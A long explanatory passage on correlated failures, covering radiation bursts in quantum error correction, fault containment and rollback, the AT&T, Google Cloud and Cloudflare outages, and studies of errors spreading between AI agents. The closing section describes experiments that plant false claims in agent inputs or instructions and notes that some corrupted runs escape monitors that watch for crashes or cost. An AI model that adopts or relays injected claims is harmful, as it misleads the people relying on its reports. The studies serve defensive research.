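### Separating the qubits

One way to limit a burst is to stop the phonons from traveling. *Characterizing Quantum Error Correction Performance of Radiation-induced Errors* (Baity, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulated a muon strike on a 17-qubit chip running a distance-three surface code. The probability of a logical error rose almost immediately to 50 percent, no better than chance. Adding a copper layer to the back of the chip reduced the damage by converting phonons into ones too weak to break electron pairs. Spacing the qubits farther apart reduced it further, but made little difference without the copper.

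Another way to limit the damage is to put the qubits on separate chips. Wu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating cosmic ray-like correlated events with a modular quantum processor*, mounted two small chips on a shared board, with soft polymer between them and no direct electrical connection. When two qubits shared a chip, at least 85 percent of the events in either one also appeared in the other, compared with about 2 percent when they were on different chips.

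A code can use this separation if each chip holds one block and an outer code connects the blocks. A strike on one chip then damages only one position of the outer code. *Tolerating Device Failure in Distributed Quantum Computing* (2026) considers encodings of this kind, in which the data can survive the failure of a whole device. Knowing which chip failed helps, because a code of distance d can repair d − 1 errors at known positions but only about half as many at unknown ones. This design requires more qubits, as well as reliable gates between chips.

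Separate chips still aren't fully independent. In Wu's experiment, each qubit had an event about every three minutes. If 2 percent of these coincided with an event on the other chip, there would be a coincidence about every two and a half hours. Wu and colleagues think these coincidences probably have a common cause, such as a shower of particles from one cosmic ray. The board beneath the chips connects them all and is also exposed. An outer code that survives the loss of only one chip could therefore still fail during a long computation.

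### Detecting a burst and adapting to it

The machine can also respond while a burst is under way. *Q3DE* (Suzuki, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for a sudden change in the syndromes, which requires no additional measurements. The system then temporarily enlarges the affected code and repeats the recent decoding, assuming higher error rates in the damaged region.

Suzuki and colleagues used burst data from chips without strong gap engineering to estimate that bursts raise the average logical error rate about a hundredfold. They assumed one 25-millisecond burst per second, so bursts are present only 2.5 percent of the time and the error rate during them must be thousands of times higher than normal. In simulations, enlarging the code cut exposure time to a burst by a factor of about 1,000, and repeating the decoding halved the effective size of the damaged region.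 For logical error rates below 10⁻¹⁰, the two methods together could need as little as a tenth as many qubits as a code that is permanently large enough to withstand bursts. The decoding hardware grew by about 40 percent.

Better decoding alone helps less. In *Iterative Decoding of Stabilizer Codes under Radiation-Induced Correlated Noise*, Nayak, Baity and colleagues (2026) simulated a muon strike on a distance-seven surface code. After 150 microseconds, the logical error probability was about 24 percent with a decoder that assumed uniform noise and still about 9 percent with one that knew the exact density of quasiparticles everywhere. They report that their own method, which estimates this density from the syndromes, closes most of the gap between the two.

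A decoder that looks for bursts can also raise false alarms. Kim (2026), in *Circuit-aware protection against burst errors in lattice surgery*, simulated a CNOT that works by merging and splitting patches of surface code. A burst-estimating decoder reduced the damage from impacts but added errors when there were no bursts. Kim estimated that it would reduce errors overall only if bursts struck at least 4.3 percent of operations. Real bursts are far rarer, so such a decoder could add more errors than it prevents, although the false-alarm rate is very uncertain.

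Kim mainly asked which ancillas to protect with strong gap engineering if a chip can't protect them all. At distance nine, protecting the ancillas for the type of check used in each merge cut the added risk from an impact by 38 percent, compared with protecting the same number in a band around the seam. Part of the benefit came from keeping ancilla errors from spreading to the data, so good circuit design still matters during a burst. At distance 13, the simulations showed no clear advantage.

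### Bursts that a surface code can survive

A system can survive a common-cause fault if the fault raises the error rate only moderately and briefly. Tan and colleagues (*Physical Review A*, 2026) simulated bursts that affect an entire surface-code block for only one round of checks. The code can tolerate more errors in such a round than it could in every round, because the following rounds, which have fewer errors, reliably detect the damage.

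In a simple model with data flips and false check readings, a burst with a 7 percent error rate lowered the threshold for the normal error rate only from about 3 to 2.7 percent. The team also modeled faults in individual gates, with a normal error rate of 0.1 percent and one burst a minute. If the error rate rose to 1.5 percent during a burst, the number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit to reach a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² less than doubled. That number rose quickly for much stronger bursts.

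Tan and colleagues assume that improved hardware has already made the bursts short and weak. But the bursts Kurilovich measured still lasted about 10 rounds, even with the echo pulses, and some of the 2021 bursts were far stronger than the simulated ones. If a qubit's lifetime falls to one microsecond, its 1 state has a 63 percent chance of decaying during a one-microsecond round. The analysis therefore gives chip designers a target that current chips don't meet.

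### Which correlations the proofs allow

Threshold proofs allow some dependence between failures. The basic argument works if, for any chosen set of k locations, the probability that all of them fail is at most pᵏ, with p below the threshold. The faults may even be coordinated, because the proof by Aliferis and colleagues covers the worst possible fault at each location.

The hourly bursts violate this condition. Suppose a burst makes 30 qubits faulty in the same round with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With p = 10⁻³, the condition allows a probability of only 10⁻⁹⁰. p would have to be about 0.48 to satisfy the condition, which is far above any threshold.

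Other proofs allow noise that lingers in the surroundings or connects distant qubits. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (Staudt, 2011) reviews threshold results for noise with weak correlations in space and time. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* extends the threshold theorem to unwanted interactions between any two qubits, provided that the total strength of the interactions acting on each qubit stays below a constant. On a flat chip, the number of qubits at a given distance grows with that distance, so the interactions must weaken faster than the inverse square of the distance.

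*Hamiltonian Formulation of Quantum Error Correction and Correlated Noise* (Novais, Mucciolo and Baranger, 2007) found a similar dividing line, based on how fast correlations decay. If they decay fast enough, the noise comes to resemble the random errors that the standard proof covers, but if they decay slowly, that proof no longer applies. *Limitations in quantum computing from resource constraints* (2020) points out that error correction can still reduce errors under noise that is too long-ranged for a threshold.

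### The dispute over real noise

Some skeptics argue that real noise will always violate the assumptions. In 2006 the mathematician Gil Kalai conjectured in *How Quantum Computers Can Fail* that when qubits are strongly correlated, their errors are too. The process that correlates the qubits might also correlate their errors; he didn't claim that entanglement itself does. If he is right, quantum codes would create the kind of noise they can't correct, because they store data in highly entangled states.

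John Preskill replied in *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing* (2012) by proving that large quantum computers can work under a class of correlated noise models. He argued that they could be impossible in principle only if quantum mechanics fails for complex entangled systems or nature imposes correlations strong enough to defeat every fault-tolerant design. Skeptics should therefore explain what physics would allow ordinary computers but forbid quantum ones. In *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (2012), he also acknowledged that a weakness of such proofs is that their conditions on the noise aren't stated in quantities experimenters can measure directly.

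Kalai later predicted in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) that near-term devices would fail to produce good-quality error-correcting codes. Google's 2024 experiment is strong evidence against this prediction. Its distance-seven surface code preserved a logical qubit for 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit lasted, and each increase of two in the code's distance roughly halved the logical error rate.

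The radiation bursts don't support Kalai's conjecture either. The 2021 experiment found them in qubits that all started in state 1, with no entanglement. They have an identifiable physical cause, and changing the thickness of the metal films removed most of their effect.

Extrapolating error rates from small codes to larger ones is risky. In *The Threshold Theorem in Watts*, Hagar (2026) takes no position on whether fault tolerance will succeed, but objects that forecasts assume the improvement Google measured at distances three to seven will continue to distance 30. That assumption relies on the disputed noise model. The repetition codes illustrate his point, since their results up to distance 11 gave no sign of the error floor that appeared at larger distances. The distance-seven surface code still makes a logical error about once in 700 rounds, far too often to reveal a floor near 10⁻¹⁰.

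## Fault containment in conventional computer systems

Putting qubits on separate chips limits how many of them one radiation strike can damage. Designers of aircraft and car electronics use the same idea when dividing a system into fault-containment regions, which are designed so that a fault inside one cannot directly disable anything outside it.

Anything that two components share may carry a fault from one to the other. Two processors with a common power supply belong to the same fault-containment region, even if they run unrelated programs, because one electrical failure stops both. Kopetz (2004) treats the region as the unit of failure in a system's fault hypothesis, the designer's statement of which faults the system must survive. A separate hypothesis covers rare events, such as a massive electrical disturbance that briefly stops all communication and disables several nodes (the computers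 on the network). The system may lose service during such an event, but it needs a plan for recovering afterward.

### Why isolation doesn't stop a wrong message

Fault-containment regions that work together have to exchange messages, and a message can be wrong. Kopetz therefore distinguishes containing a fault from containing the errors it produces. Separate power supplies and housings keep a failed node from disabling its neighbors, but a working neighbor may still receive a wrong number and calculate with it. The message has to be checked outside the sender's region, because the fault that corrupted it could also have disabled a check inside that region.

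Timing errors are the easiest to contain this way. Suppose four nodes share a bus, a set of wires that carries one message at a time, and each may transmit for one millisecond in every four. If one node fails and transmits constantly, the three working nodes can't communicate. The usual remedy is a guardian, a small independent device that connects the node's transmitter to the bus only during its assigned millisecond. The failed node can then disrupt only its own quarter of the time, and the other three can still communicate.

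The guardian needs access to the time but doesn't have to interpret the messages. *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, by Kopetz and Bauer, describes a design in which all nodes keep a common, fault-tolerant time and use it to specify exactly when they communicate. If the guardian relied on the node's own clock, a fault in that clock would shift both the transmission and the window meant to restrict it. A faulty guardian may block a healthy node from transmitting, but the system has to survive the loss of one node anyway.

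A guardian of this kind doesn't stop messages with wrong content. If a sensor reads 80 degrees when the temperature is 8, the guardian still lets the message through because it arrives on schedule. The receivers need other evidence, such as readings from two more sensors in separate regions. If both of those read 8, the median of the three readings is 8. AI agents present the same problem, because isolating them from one another doesn't make their reports correct.

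### Rollback and the domino effect

Some errors get past every check and are discovered only later. A conventional program can prepare for this by saving a copy of its state from time to time. When it detects an error, it returns to the latest copy, called a recovery point, and runs again from there.

Rollback becomes harder when programs exchange messages. Suppose program A sends program B a message and then rolls back to a point before it sent the message. On the second run, A may send a different message or none at all. B has already used the original message, so it has to roll back too. In 1975 the computer scientist Brian Randell described how this can set off a chain of rollbacks, which he called the domino effect.

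In the following example, A detects an error after ten minutes:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and B both save their states |
| 2 | B sends a message to A |
| 3 | A saves its state |
| 4 | A sends a message to B |
| 5 | B saves its state |
| 6 | B sends a message to A |
| 7 | A saves its state |
| 8 | A sends a message to B |
| 9 | B saves its state |
| 10 | A detects an error |

A returns to its saved state from minute 7, which undoes the message it sent at minute 8. B's saved state from minute 9 depends on that message, so B has to return to minute 5. This undoes B's message from minute 6 and sends A back to minute 3. A's message from minute 4 is then undone, so B returns to the start. That undoes B's message from minute 2, so A also returns to the start. Both programs lose all ten minutes of work, although each had saved its state every few minutes.

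Coordinated recovery points prevent this. Suppose A and B both stop sending at minute 5, wait for any messages in transit to arrive, and save their states together. When A detects its error, both return to minute 5. Both programs keep the messages from minutes 2 and 4 and lose those from minutes 6 and 8. Every message was either sent and received before the save or sent and received after it, so neither program has to go back further.

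Randell proposed a version of this for groups of programs, which he called a conversation. The programs save their states as they enter, exchange messages only with one another, and leave together once all have passed a test. The domino effect can't spread outside the group or force a program back past the state it saved on entering. But fast programs have to wait for slow ones, and an error in one program makes all of them lose their work since they entered.

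Rollback can't undo a payment or a phone call that has already left the system. It also works poorly against software bugs. A temporary electrical fault will probably not recur on the second run, but a program that crashes on a certain input will crash again if it restarts and reads the same input. Randell proposed switching to a differently written program after the rollback. Large networks usually restart the same program, which has turned some small faults into national or worldwide outages.

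### The AT&T failure of 1990

In mid-December 1989, AT&T loaded new software onto all 114 large switching computers in its long-distance telephone network. A month later, a minor equipment fault in New York set off a chain reaction. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, and BTW Media summarizes the company's own technical report.

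On the afternoon of January 15, the New York switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset faulty equipment. It notified the other switches, as designed, and then resumed work. Under the old software, a recovering switch sent a message that it was back, and its neighbors double-checked its status. The new software saved time by treating the first call message from the switch as proof that it was back. A neighbor that received this message began to update its records.

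The bug was in this update. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second while the update was under way, they could damage data in the neighbor's signaling processor and force it to restart. A duplicate processor took over, but it ran the same software, and another pair of messages could disable it in the same way. The neighbor then took itself out of service to avoid spreading the problem. When it returned to service, its call messages triggered the bug in other switches, and their recovery triggered it in still more.

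Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, traces the bug to a misplaced "break" command, which exits a section of code early. The command made the program skip the step that located the message's data, so the next step overwrote other data. BTW Media cautions that the original source code isn't public, so this detail is unconfirmed.

The call messages were valid, so a guardian that inspected each one would have found nothing to block. The switches were in different cities and had their own hardware, which protected them from one another's electrical faults but not from a bug they all shared. The feature that took a faulty switch out of service contributed to the problem, because every withdrawal led to another recovery.

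The disruption lasted from about 2:25 to 11:30 p.m. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that 83 million of the 148 million calls dialed on the network that day went through, so about 65 million did not.

Engineers stopped the cycle by suspending signaling traffic on backup links, which reduced the messages reaching the processors. This kind of bug is triggered by messages that arrive close together, and if messages arrive at random times, halving their rate cuts the number of close pairs to about a quarter. The next day AT&T went back to the old program. It then reproduced the bug in a laboratory, corrected it and tested the new version before restoring the backup links. In 1991, after similar trouble at two regional companies, federal regulators planned to ask telephone companies for safeguards against failures that spread, according to the Los Angeles Times'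 *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

### Bad data at Google Cloud and Cloudflare

In the AT&T failure, each switch had to fail and recover before it could affect the next. Two outages in 2025 spread much faster because a distribution system delivered the same bad data to machines around the world within seconds or minutes.

In each Google Cloud region, a program called Service Control checks incoming requests against policies and usage quotas. Google released new quota-checking code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, so the rollout never triggered it (Google incident report, quoted in Willison, 2025).

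That policy change came on June 12, 2025, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and mistakenly contained blank fields. According to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer, the database replicated the change worldwide within seconds. Service Control then read the blank fields in every region and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same data and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a switch to disable the faulty check within 40, Cyber Security News reported. The incident lasted three hours. Most regions recovered within two, but Google Cloud's status notice says an overloaded database delayed recovery in one large American region. Many copies of Service Control had restarted at once and overloaded the database by querying it together. BestHub explains that they had no randomized backoff, a rule that makes each program wait for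 a random and increasing time between attempts. The outage also affected companies that depended on Google, including GitLab, whose *Incident Review* records 2 hours and 56 minutes in which several of its services were down or badly degraded.

Google promised to let requests through when a check of this kind fails, to distribute global data in stages, and to put new features in critical programs behind switches that are off by default.

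The November 18 outage at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, began with a harmless-looking change to database permissions, according to the account Cloudflare (2025) published that day. Its software for detecting automated visitors uses a list of traits, called features, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. After the permissions change at 11:05 UTC, the query began to return duplicate rows. The list normally had about 60 features, and the traffic software had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the list past that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the list.

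At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and inserted an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

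Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which received the same file but didn't crash. Instead, it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, a wrong value that looked like an ordinary result. Websites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away many real people.

A second outage on December 5 affected 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies a weakness common to both outages. The company had long released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds.

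Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), dated May 1, announced that the repairs were complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if error rates rise. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it can let traffic through unchecked where that is better than an outage. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. It expects that the system would now catch the November file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic, though this is a prediction about a repeat of a known failure. In an April 2026 drill, more than 200 staff practiced emergency access to the company's tools.

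### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout limits the damage only if the first stage reveals the problem. Suppose a bug makes one request in 1,000 fail. If the first stage handles 500 requests, the chance that none of them fails is 61 percent (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 5,000 requests, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. A larger first stage is therefore more likely to reveal the bug, but it also exposes more customers to it.

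Running code under more traffic won't reveal a bug unless something triggers it. AT&T's software ran on every switch for a month, including the busy Christmas season, before a switch recovered under the conditions that triggered the bug. Google rolled out its code to every region before any policy triggered the crash. A safe code release is weak evidence that the code will handle later data safely, so the data needs its own staged rollout. Testers can also create rare conditions deliberately, for example by restarting a switch under heavy traffic or giving a program blank fields.

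Gradual distribution delays updates. Cloudflare updates its bot features every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. If each update took 30 minutes to reach the last machines, those machines would be running a list about six versions old. Keeping the last good file causes no delay when the new file is sound, but it protects only against files that the program can recognize as bad.

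### Shuffle sharding

Some customer requests crash any server that handles them. If a service has eight servers and any of them can handle any customer's requests, a customer who keeps retrying such a request may crash all eight. Operators can limit the damage by assigning each customer to only a few of the servers, called a shard.

When eight servers are divided into four fixed pairs, one customer's bad requests disable one pair and cut off every other customer on it. That is a quarter of all customers if the pairs are evenly used. Shuffle sharding instead assigns each customer one of the 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If customers are spread evenly over these, the same requests fully cut off only the customers with the same pair, or 1/28 of the total (about 3.6 percent).

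More customers notice something, however. Each of the two failed servers also belongs to six other pairs, so 12 of the 28 pairs lose one server and keep the other:

| Customers who lose | Four fixed pairs | Shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Both servers | 25% | 3.6% |
| One server | 0% | 42.9% |
| Neither server | 75% | 53.6% |

Two of the eight servers are down in either design, but shuffle sharding spreads the loss so that most of the affected customers still have a working server. Their software has to retry failed requests on that server, which needs spare capacity to handle them. If every customer sends the same amount of traffic and divides it equally between two servers, the load on each of the six remaining servers rises by about 29 percent. Without spare capacity, those servers could overload and fail too.

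The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. With 100 servers and five per customer, about 75 million shards are possible, compared with 20 fixed groups of five. Most other customers would share at most one server with the customer who sends the bad requests.

These figures assume that only one customer's requests trigger the fault. If the operator sends a bad configuration file to all eight servers, every pair fails. Shuffle sharding therefore gives no protection against a common-cause fault like the ones at Google and Cloudflare, unless the operator also updates the servers at different times. Even then, the size of the first batch matters, because updating two servers puts at most 1/28 of customers entirely on the new version, while updating four puts 6/28, or 21 percent, entirely on it.

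## How errors spread between AI agents through messages and shared input

Suppose ten subagents report to an orchestrator that still reaches the right answer if at most two reports are wrong. If each report is wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others, three or more are wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. Now suppose the subagents make no mistakes of their own but all rely on one document, which is wrong with probability 0.05. All ten reports are then wrong 5 percent of the time, so the orchestrator fails about four times as often.

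Both cases average half a wrong report per task, but the wrong reports caused by the shared document occur together. Adding subagents helps only against independent errors. With 20 subagents and an orchestrator that tolerates four wrong reports, independent errors exceed that limit about 0.3 percent of the time, while errors from the shared document still exceed it 5 percent of the time.

Careful subagents reduce the danger less than one might expect. If each subagent independently notices the document's error half the time, three or more of the ten still miss it 95 percent of the time, and the orchestrator's overall failure rate is 4.7 percent. If each catches the error 80 percent of the time, the failure rate is 1.6 percent, still higher than the rate for independent errors.

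An error that starts with one subagent can have the same effect if the orchestrator copies it into its instructions to the others.

### Errors in shared and private input

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in shared input with errors that reach only one agent. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers ran each question twice with the same model and arrangement of agents, once with the original material and once after a language model had made a small, fluent change to it, such as a different name, date or quantity. The change reached every agent that read the shared input under common exposure, but only one agent under localized exposure.

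The tests covered three models from the Qwen family and six workflows: agents working in sequence, voting in parallel, debating, reporting through a hierarchy, revising over several rounds of feedback, and exchanging messages in a mesh. Averaged over the six workflows, factual errors lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points under common exposure, depending on the model, but by only about 2 to 4 points under localized exposure. Common exposure did more damage in every combination tested.

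The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every arrangement when nobody had tampered with the input. Under common exposure, its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 percentage points in the multi-agent workflows, partly because it had more correct answers to lose. The loss also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh but only from 34 to 28 percent in the feedback workflow.

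Common exposure also gives the error to more agents, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra damage comes from the number of agents affected and how much comes from all of them receiving the same error. An experiment that gave each agent a different wrong fact would separate these two effects. Ten different mistakes would conflict with one another, which might alert an orchestrator to the problem.

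Some of the damage occurs without errors passing between agents. A single agent may answer wrongly after reading an altered passage, and under common exposure every agent has the error before any agent sends a message. Localized exposure provides better evidence about how errors spread through messages. The small losses there suggest that an error in one agent's input seldom changed the final answer, presumably because other agents still had the correct text.

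### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the effect on a whole system from how each agent responds to a change in its input. For every step of a workflow, a language model scored how much the agent's input differed between the two runs, and how much its output did. It gave separate scores, from 0 to 1, for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task.

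The method describes each agent by two matrices, A and M, which the team estimated from a set of practice questions:

change in input = A × (changes in the source and in upstream outputs)

change in output = M × (change in input)

In a simplified example with one score, an altered date changes the first agent's input by 0.5. This agent usually passes on 60 percent of such a change, so the predicted change in its output is 0.3. A second agent reads this output along with other material, so its input changes by only half as much, 0.15. If it passes on 40 percent of that, its output changes by 0.06. When several routes lead to the final agent, the method adds their contributions. It needs only the measured change at the source and the layout of the workflow, because it predicts the changes in between.

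On new questions, the method was good at ranking conditions by how strongly the final output responded. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A method that linked the source directly to the final output, ignoring the steps in between, scored 0.36 to 0.58. The size of the response was harder to predict. The new method's average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct method. In a wider test on ten subjects, rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

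These predictions concern changes in content, which aren't the same as wrong answers. The method also predicts no change when nothing has changed at the source, so it can't predict mistakes that agents make on their own. The scoring wasn't fully blind, because the language model that did it was given information about the injected error, though it was told not to treat that information as evidence.

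The threshold proof for quantum computers also derives a result about a whole system from the behavior of its parts, but it assumes a limit on each part's behavior that holds even in the worst case. The agents' matrices are fitted averages, so they can show which workflow is more fragile but can't guarantee that a workflow is safe.

The same approach can help find where an error began. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the record of the run. Choosing the agent that had changed the most was right only 43 percent of the time, because agents downstream of the fault change too. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited raised this to 77 percent. A later section describes how the team used such estimates for repairs.

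### A model of contagion

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats an error more like an infection. An agent adopts a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. In each round, every agent that has adopted the claim has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

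If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the other is the chance that it newly adopts the claim from at least one source. With β = 0.4, an agent that reads one adopter's message has a 40 percent chance of adopting the claim. If it reads messages from three adopters, the chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent.

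That calculation treats the three messages as independent. If all three repeat the same document in similar words, an agent that rejects one is likely to reject the others, so the true probability could be much closer to 40 percent.

To find out when a claim spreads, the team considered the early stage, when few agents have adopted it. The equation then simplifies to

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t),

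where s(t) lists the probabilities for all the agents and I is the identity matrix. Here A is a table of the network, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. According to this approximation, the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues.

The spectral radius measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If five agents all read one another's messages, a claim can move from any agent to four others at each step, so the spectral radius is 4. In a star, where an orchestrator exchanges messages with four subagents, a claim can move from the orchestrator to any of the four, but from a subagent only back to the orchestrator. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two steps, and the spectral radius is 2. In a one-way chain of five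 agents, no route has more than four links, so the spectral radius is 0.

### Why the criterion fails for a one-way chain

A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so under the criterion no claim can spread along it, however readily each agent passes claims on. Many agent pipelines are one-way chains, so this result would be very reassuring if it were correct.

Xie and colleagues tested the model with five agents, five rounds of messages and 20 trials per network. They call one of their networks "layered," but it was in fact a strict one-way chain. The last column of the table shows the average share of agents that the tracked text had reached by the end:

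| Network of five agents | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

So the text reached 92 percent of the agents in the one-way chain, where the criterion predicted no spread. The team also tested a chain in which each link had a 30 percent chance of working in both directions. A single two-way link is enough to raise the spectral radius to 1, which puts the network well above the criterion's threshold. Yet the text reached only 82 percent of the agents, fewer than in the one-way chain.

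A criterion for long-run growth is the wrong test for a process that ends after a few steps. Sustained growth requires a loop, so that agents can pass a claim back to those who have dropped it. A chain has no loops, so any claim eventually disappears from it. But with δ = 0.005, an agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average, and a typical pipeline finishes its task long before then. One pass down the chain is enough to do the damage. If each link transmits a claim with probability 0.92, the claim has a 72 percent chance of reaching the fifth agent in that pass.

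The criterion isn't very informative for other networks either. Any network with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so when δ is close to zero, almost any transmission probability satisfies the criterion. Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic for early analysis and caution that it isn't a calibrated predictor of risk.

The near-zero recovery rates also call for caution. The team tracked a random, meaningless codeword in these trials, so agents had no reason to reject it. Once all five agents had repeated the codeword, the team counted them as keeping it for the rest of the trial, which ruled out any later recovery. The model's close fit is weak evidence that the model is right, because it had two adjustable parameters to match four data points per network.

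But false claims can also spread widely. In a separate experiment, the team gave the first agent a false claim in each of six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and 89 percent had in the sixth, a one-way chain. Some of the systems included an agent to review the work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. The first agent received the claim in its instructions, which language models tend to follow, but the other agents picked it up from the work passed to them.

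### When later agents remove errors

Other experiments found that errors shrink as they pass from agent to agent. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three agents write short factual texts on ten topics, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The team planted no errors in these 500 runs, so it measured only mistakes the models made on their own.

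The team scored each answer by splitting it into individual claims and estimating how poorly the facts supported each one. A hallucination score of 0 means that every claim has full support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Despite the improvement, factual accuracy, which the team measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. The records of individual claims help explain the drop. As the tracked claims passed from one agent to the next, 35 percent were errors that were corrected, 19 percent were errors that became weaker, 21 percent were errors that survived, and 7 percent were errors that got worse. But the agents also deleted 11 percent of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4 percent that had been correct, so part of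 the improvement came from making fewer claims.

Much of the rest may come from a difference between models. The averages that Jamshidi and colleagues report for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote the third. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

The team also ran the same three models in all six orders, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it came first. The same model therefore did better after reading other agents' answers, and that improvement accounts for a little more than half of the fall in the three-agent chains. Some of the gain may not require other agents, since a single model reached 0.371 by revising its own answer.

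### Detours and silent changes

Correction is less reliable when the error is in the data. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agents 32 tasks that came with spreadsheets, documents, images or recordings. Specialist agents extracted the information and wrote their results to a shared workspace, and a coordinator chose which agent would act next. The researchers altered the extracted information in realistic ways, for example by swapping columns, changing units or adding the kind of mistakes that scanning software makes. They then compared each run with a clean run of the same task:

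| Steps compared with the clean run | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same | 4.5% | 15.3% |

The answer changed in 55 percent of the 614 pairs. In most of the others, the agents took a different route but still reached the original answer. In one case, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine, with repeated calculations and extra fact-checking, but the answer stayed the same. The researchers call this recovery, but it means only that the answer matched the clean run's, which may have been wrong.

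The most worrying runs are the 15 percent in which the agents took the usual steps but reached a different answer. In one, a watermark on an image led the agents to leave some entries out of a list of fractions, although they called the same tools in the same order as before. These runs cost about as much as the clean ones, so a monitor that checks for crashes, retries or unusual expense would miss them.

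Processing more text didn't guarantee recovery either. With GPT-5-mini, watermarks roughly doubled the text the agents processed in a typical run, but only 7 percent of those runs ended with the original answer. Recovery also varied by model. GPT-5-mini deviated and then returned to the original answer in 49 percent of its runs, compared with 35 percent for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 38 percent for Qwen3-235B.

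### The orchestrator as filter and as source

Many designs send all messages through an orchestrator, which can check the subagents' work before passing it on. Xie and colleagues tested two such systems by introducing a false claim at different agents. When the claim started with a subagent, the infection rate was about 16 percent in one system and 10 percent in the other. When it started with the orchestrator, the rate was 100 percent in both. An orchestrator can stop most errors that come from subagents, but it passes its own errors to all of them. Von Neumann's bundles have the same weakness if a single gate drives all the wires in a bundle.

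*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking figures in favor of orchestrators: errors were amplified 17.2 times in systems of independent agents but only 4.4 times in systems with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents generated. They are not failure rates. The multi-agent systems failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

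Failures could not have increased seventeenfold on most of these tasks, because a single agent already failed too often. On the task that involves crafting objects in Minecraft, it failed 43 percent of the time. The seventeenfold figure also doesn't measure how errors spread between agents, because the independent agents never saw one another's work. A final step joined their reports without comparing them, so errors passed unchecked into the result.

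The value of an orchestrator depended on the task. In financial analysis, where several agents can look into different questions at once, the success rate rose from 35 percent for a single agent to 63 percent for a team with an orchestrator. In the crafting task, where each step depends on the previous one, it fell from 57 to 28 percent, and independent agents did even worse, at 17 percent. On a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent and the team with an orchestrator did 19 percent worse, although each of these results rests on only 20 tasks per model.

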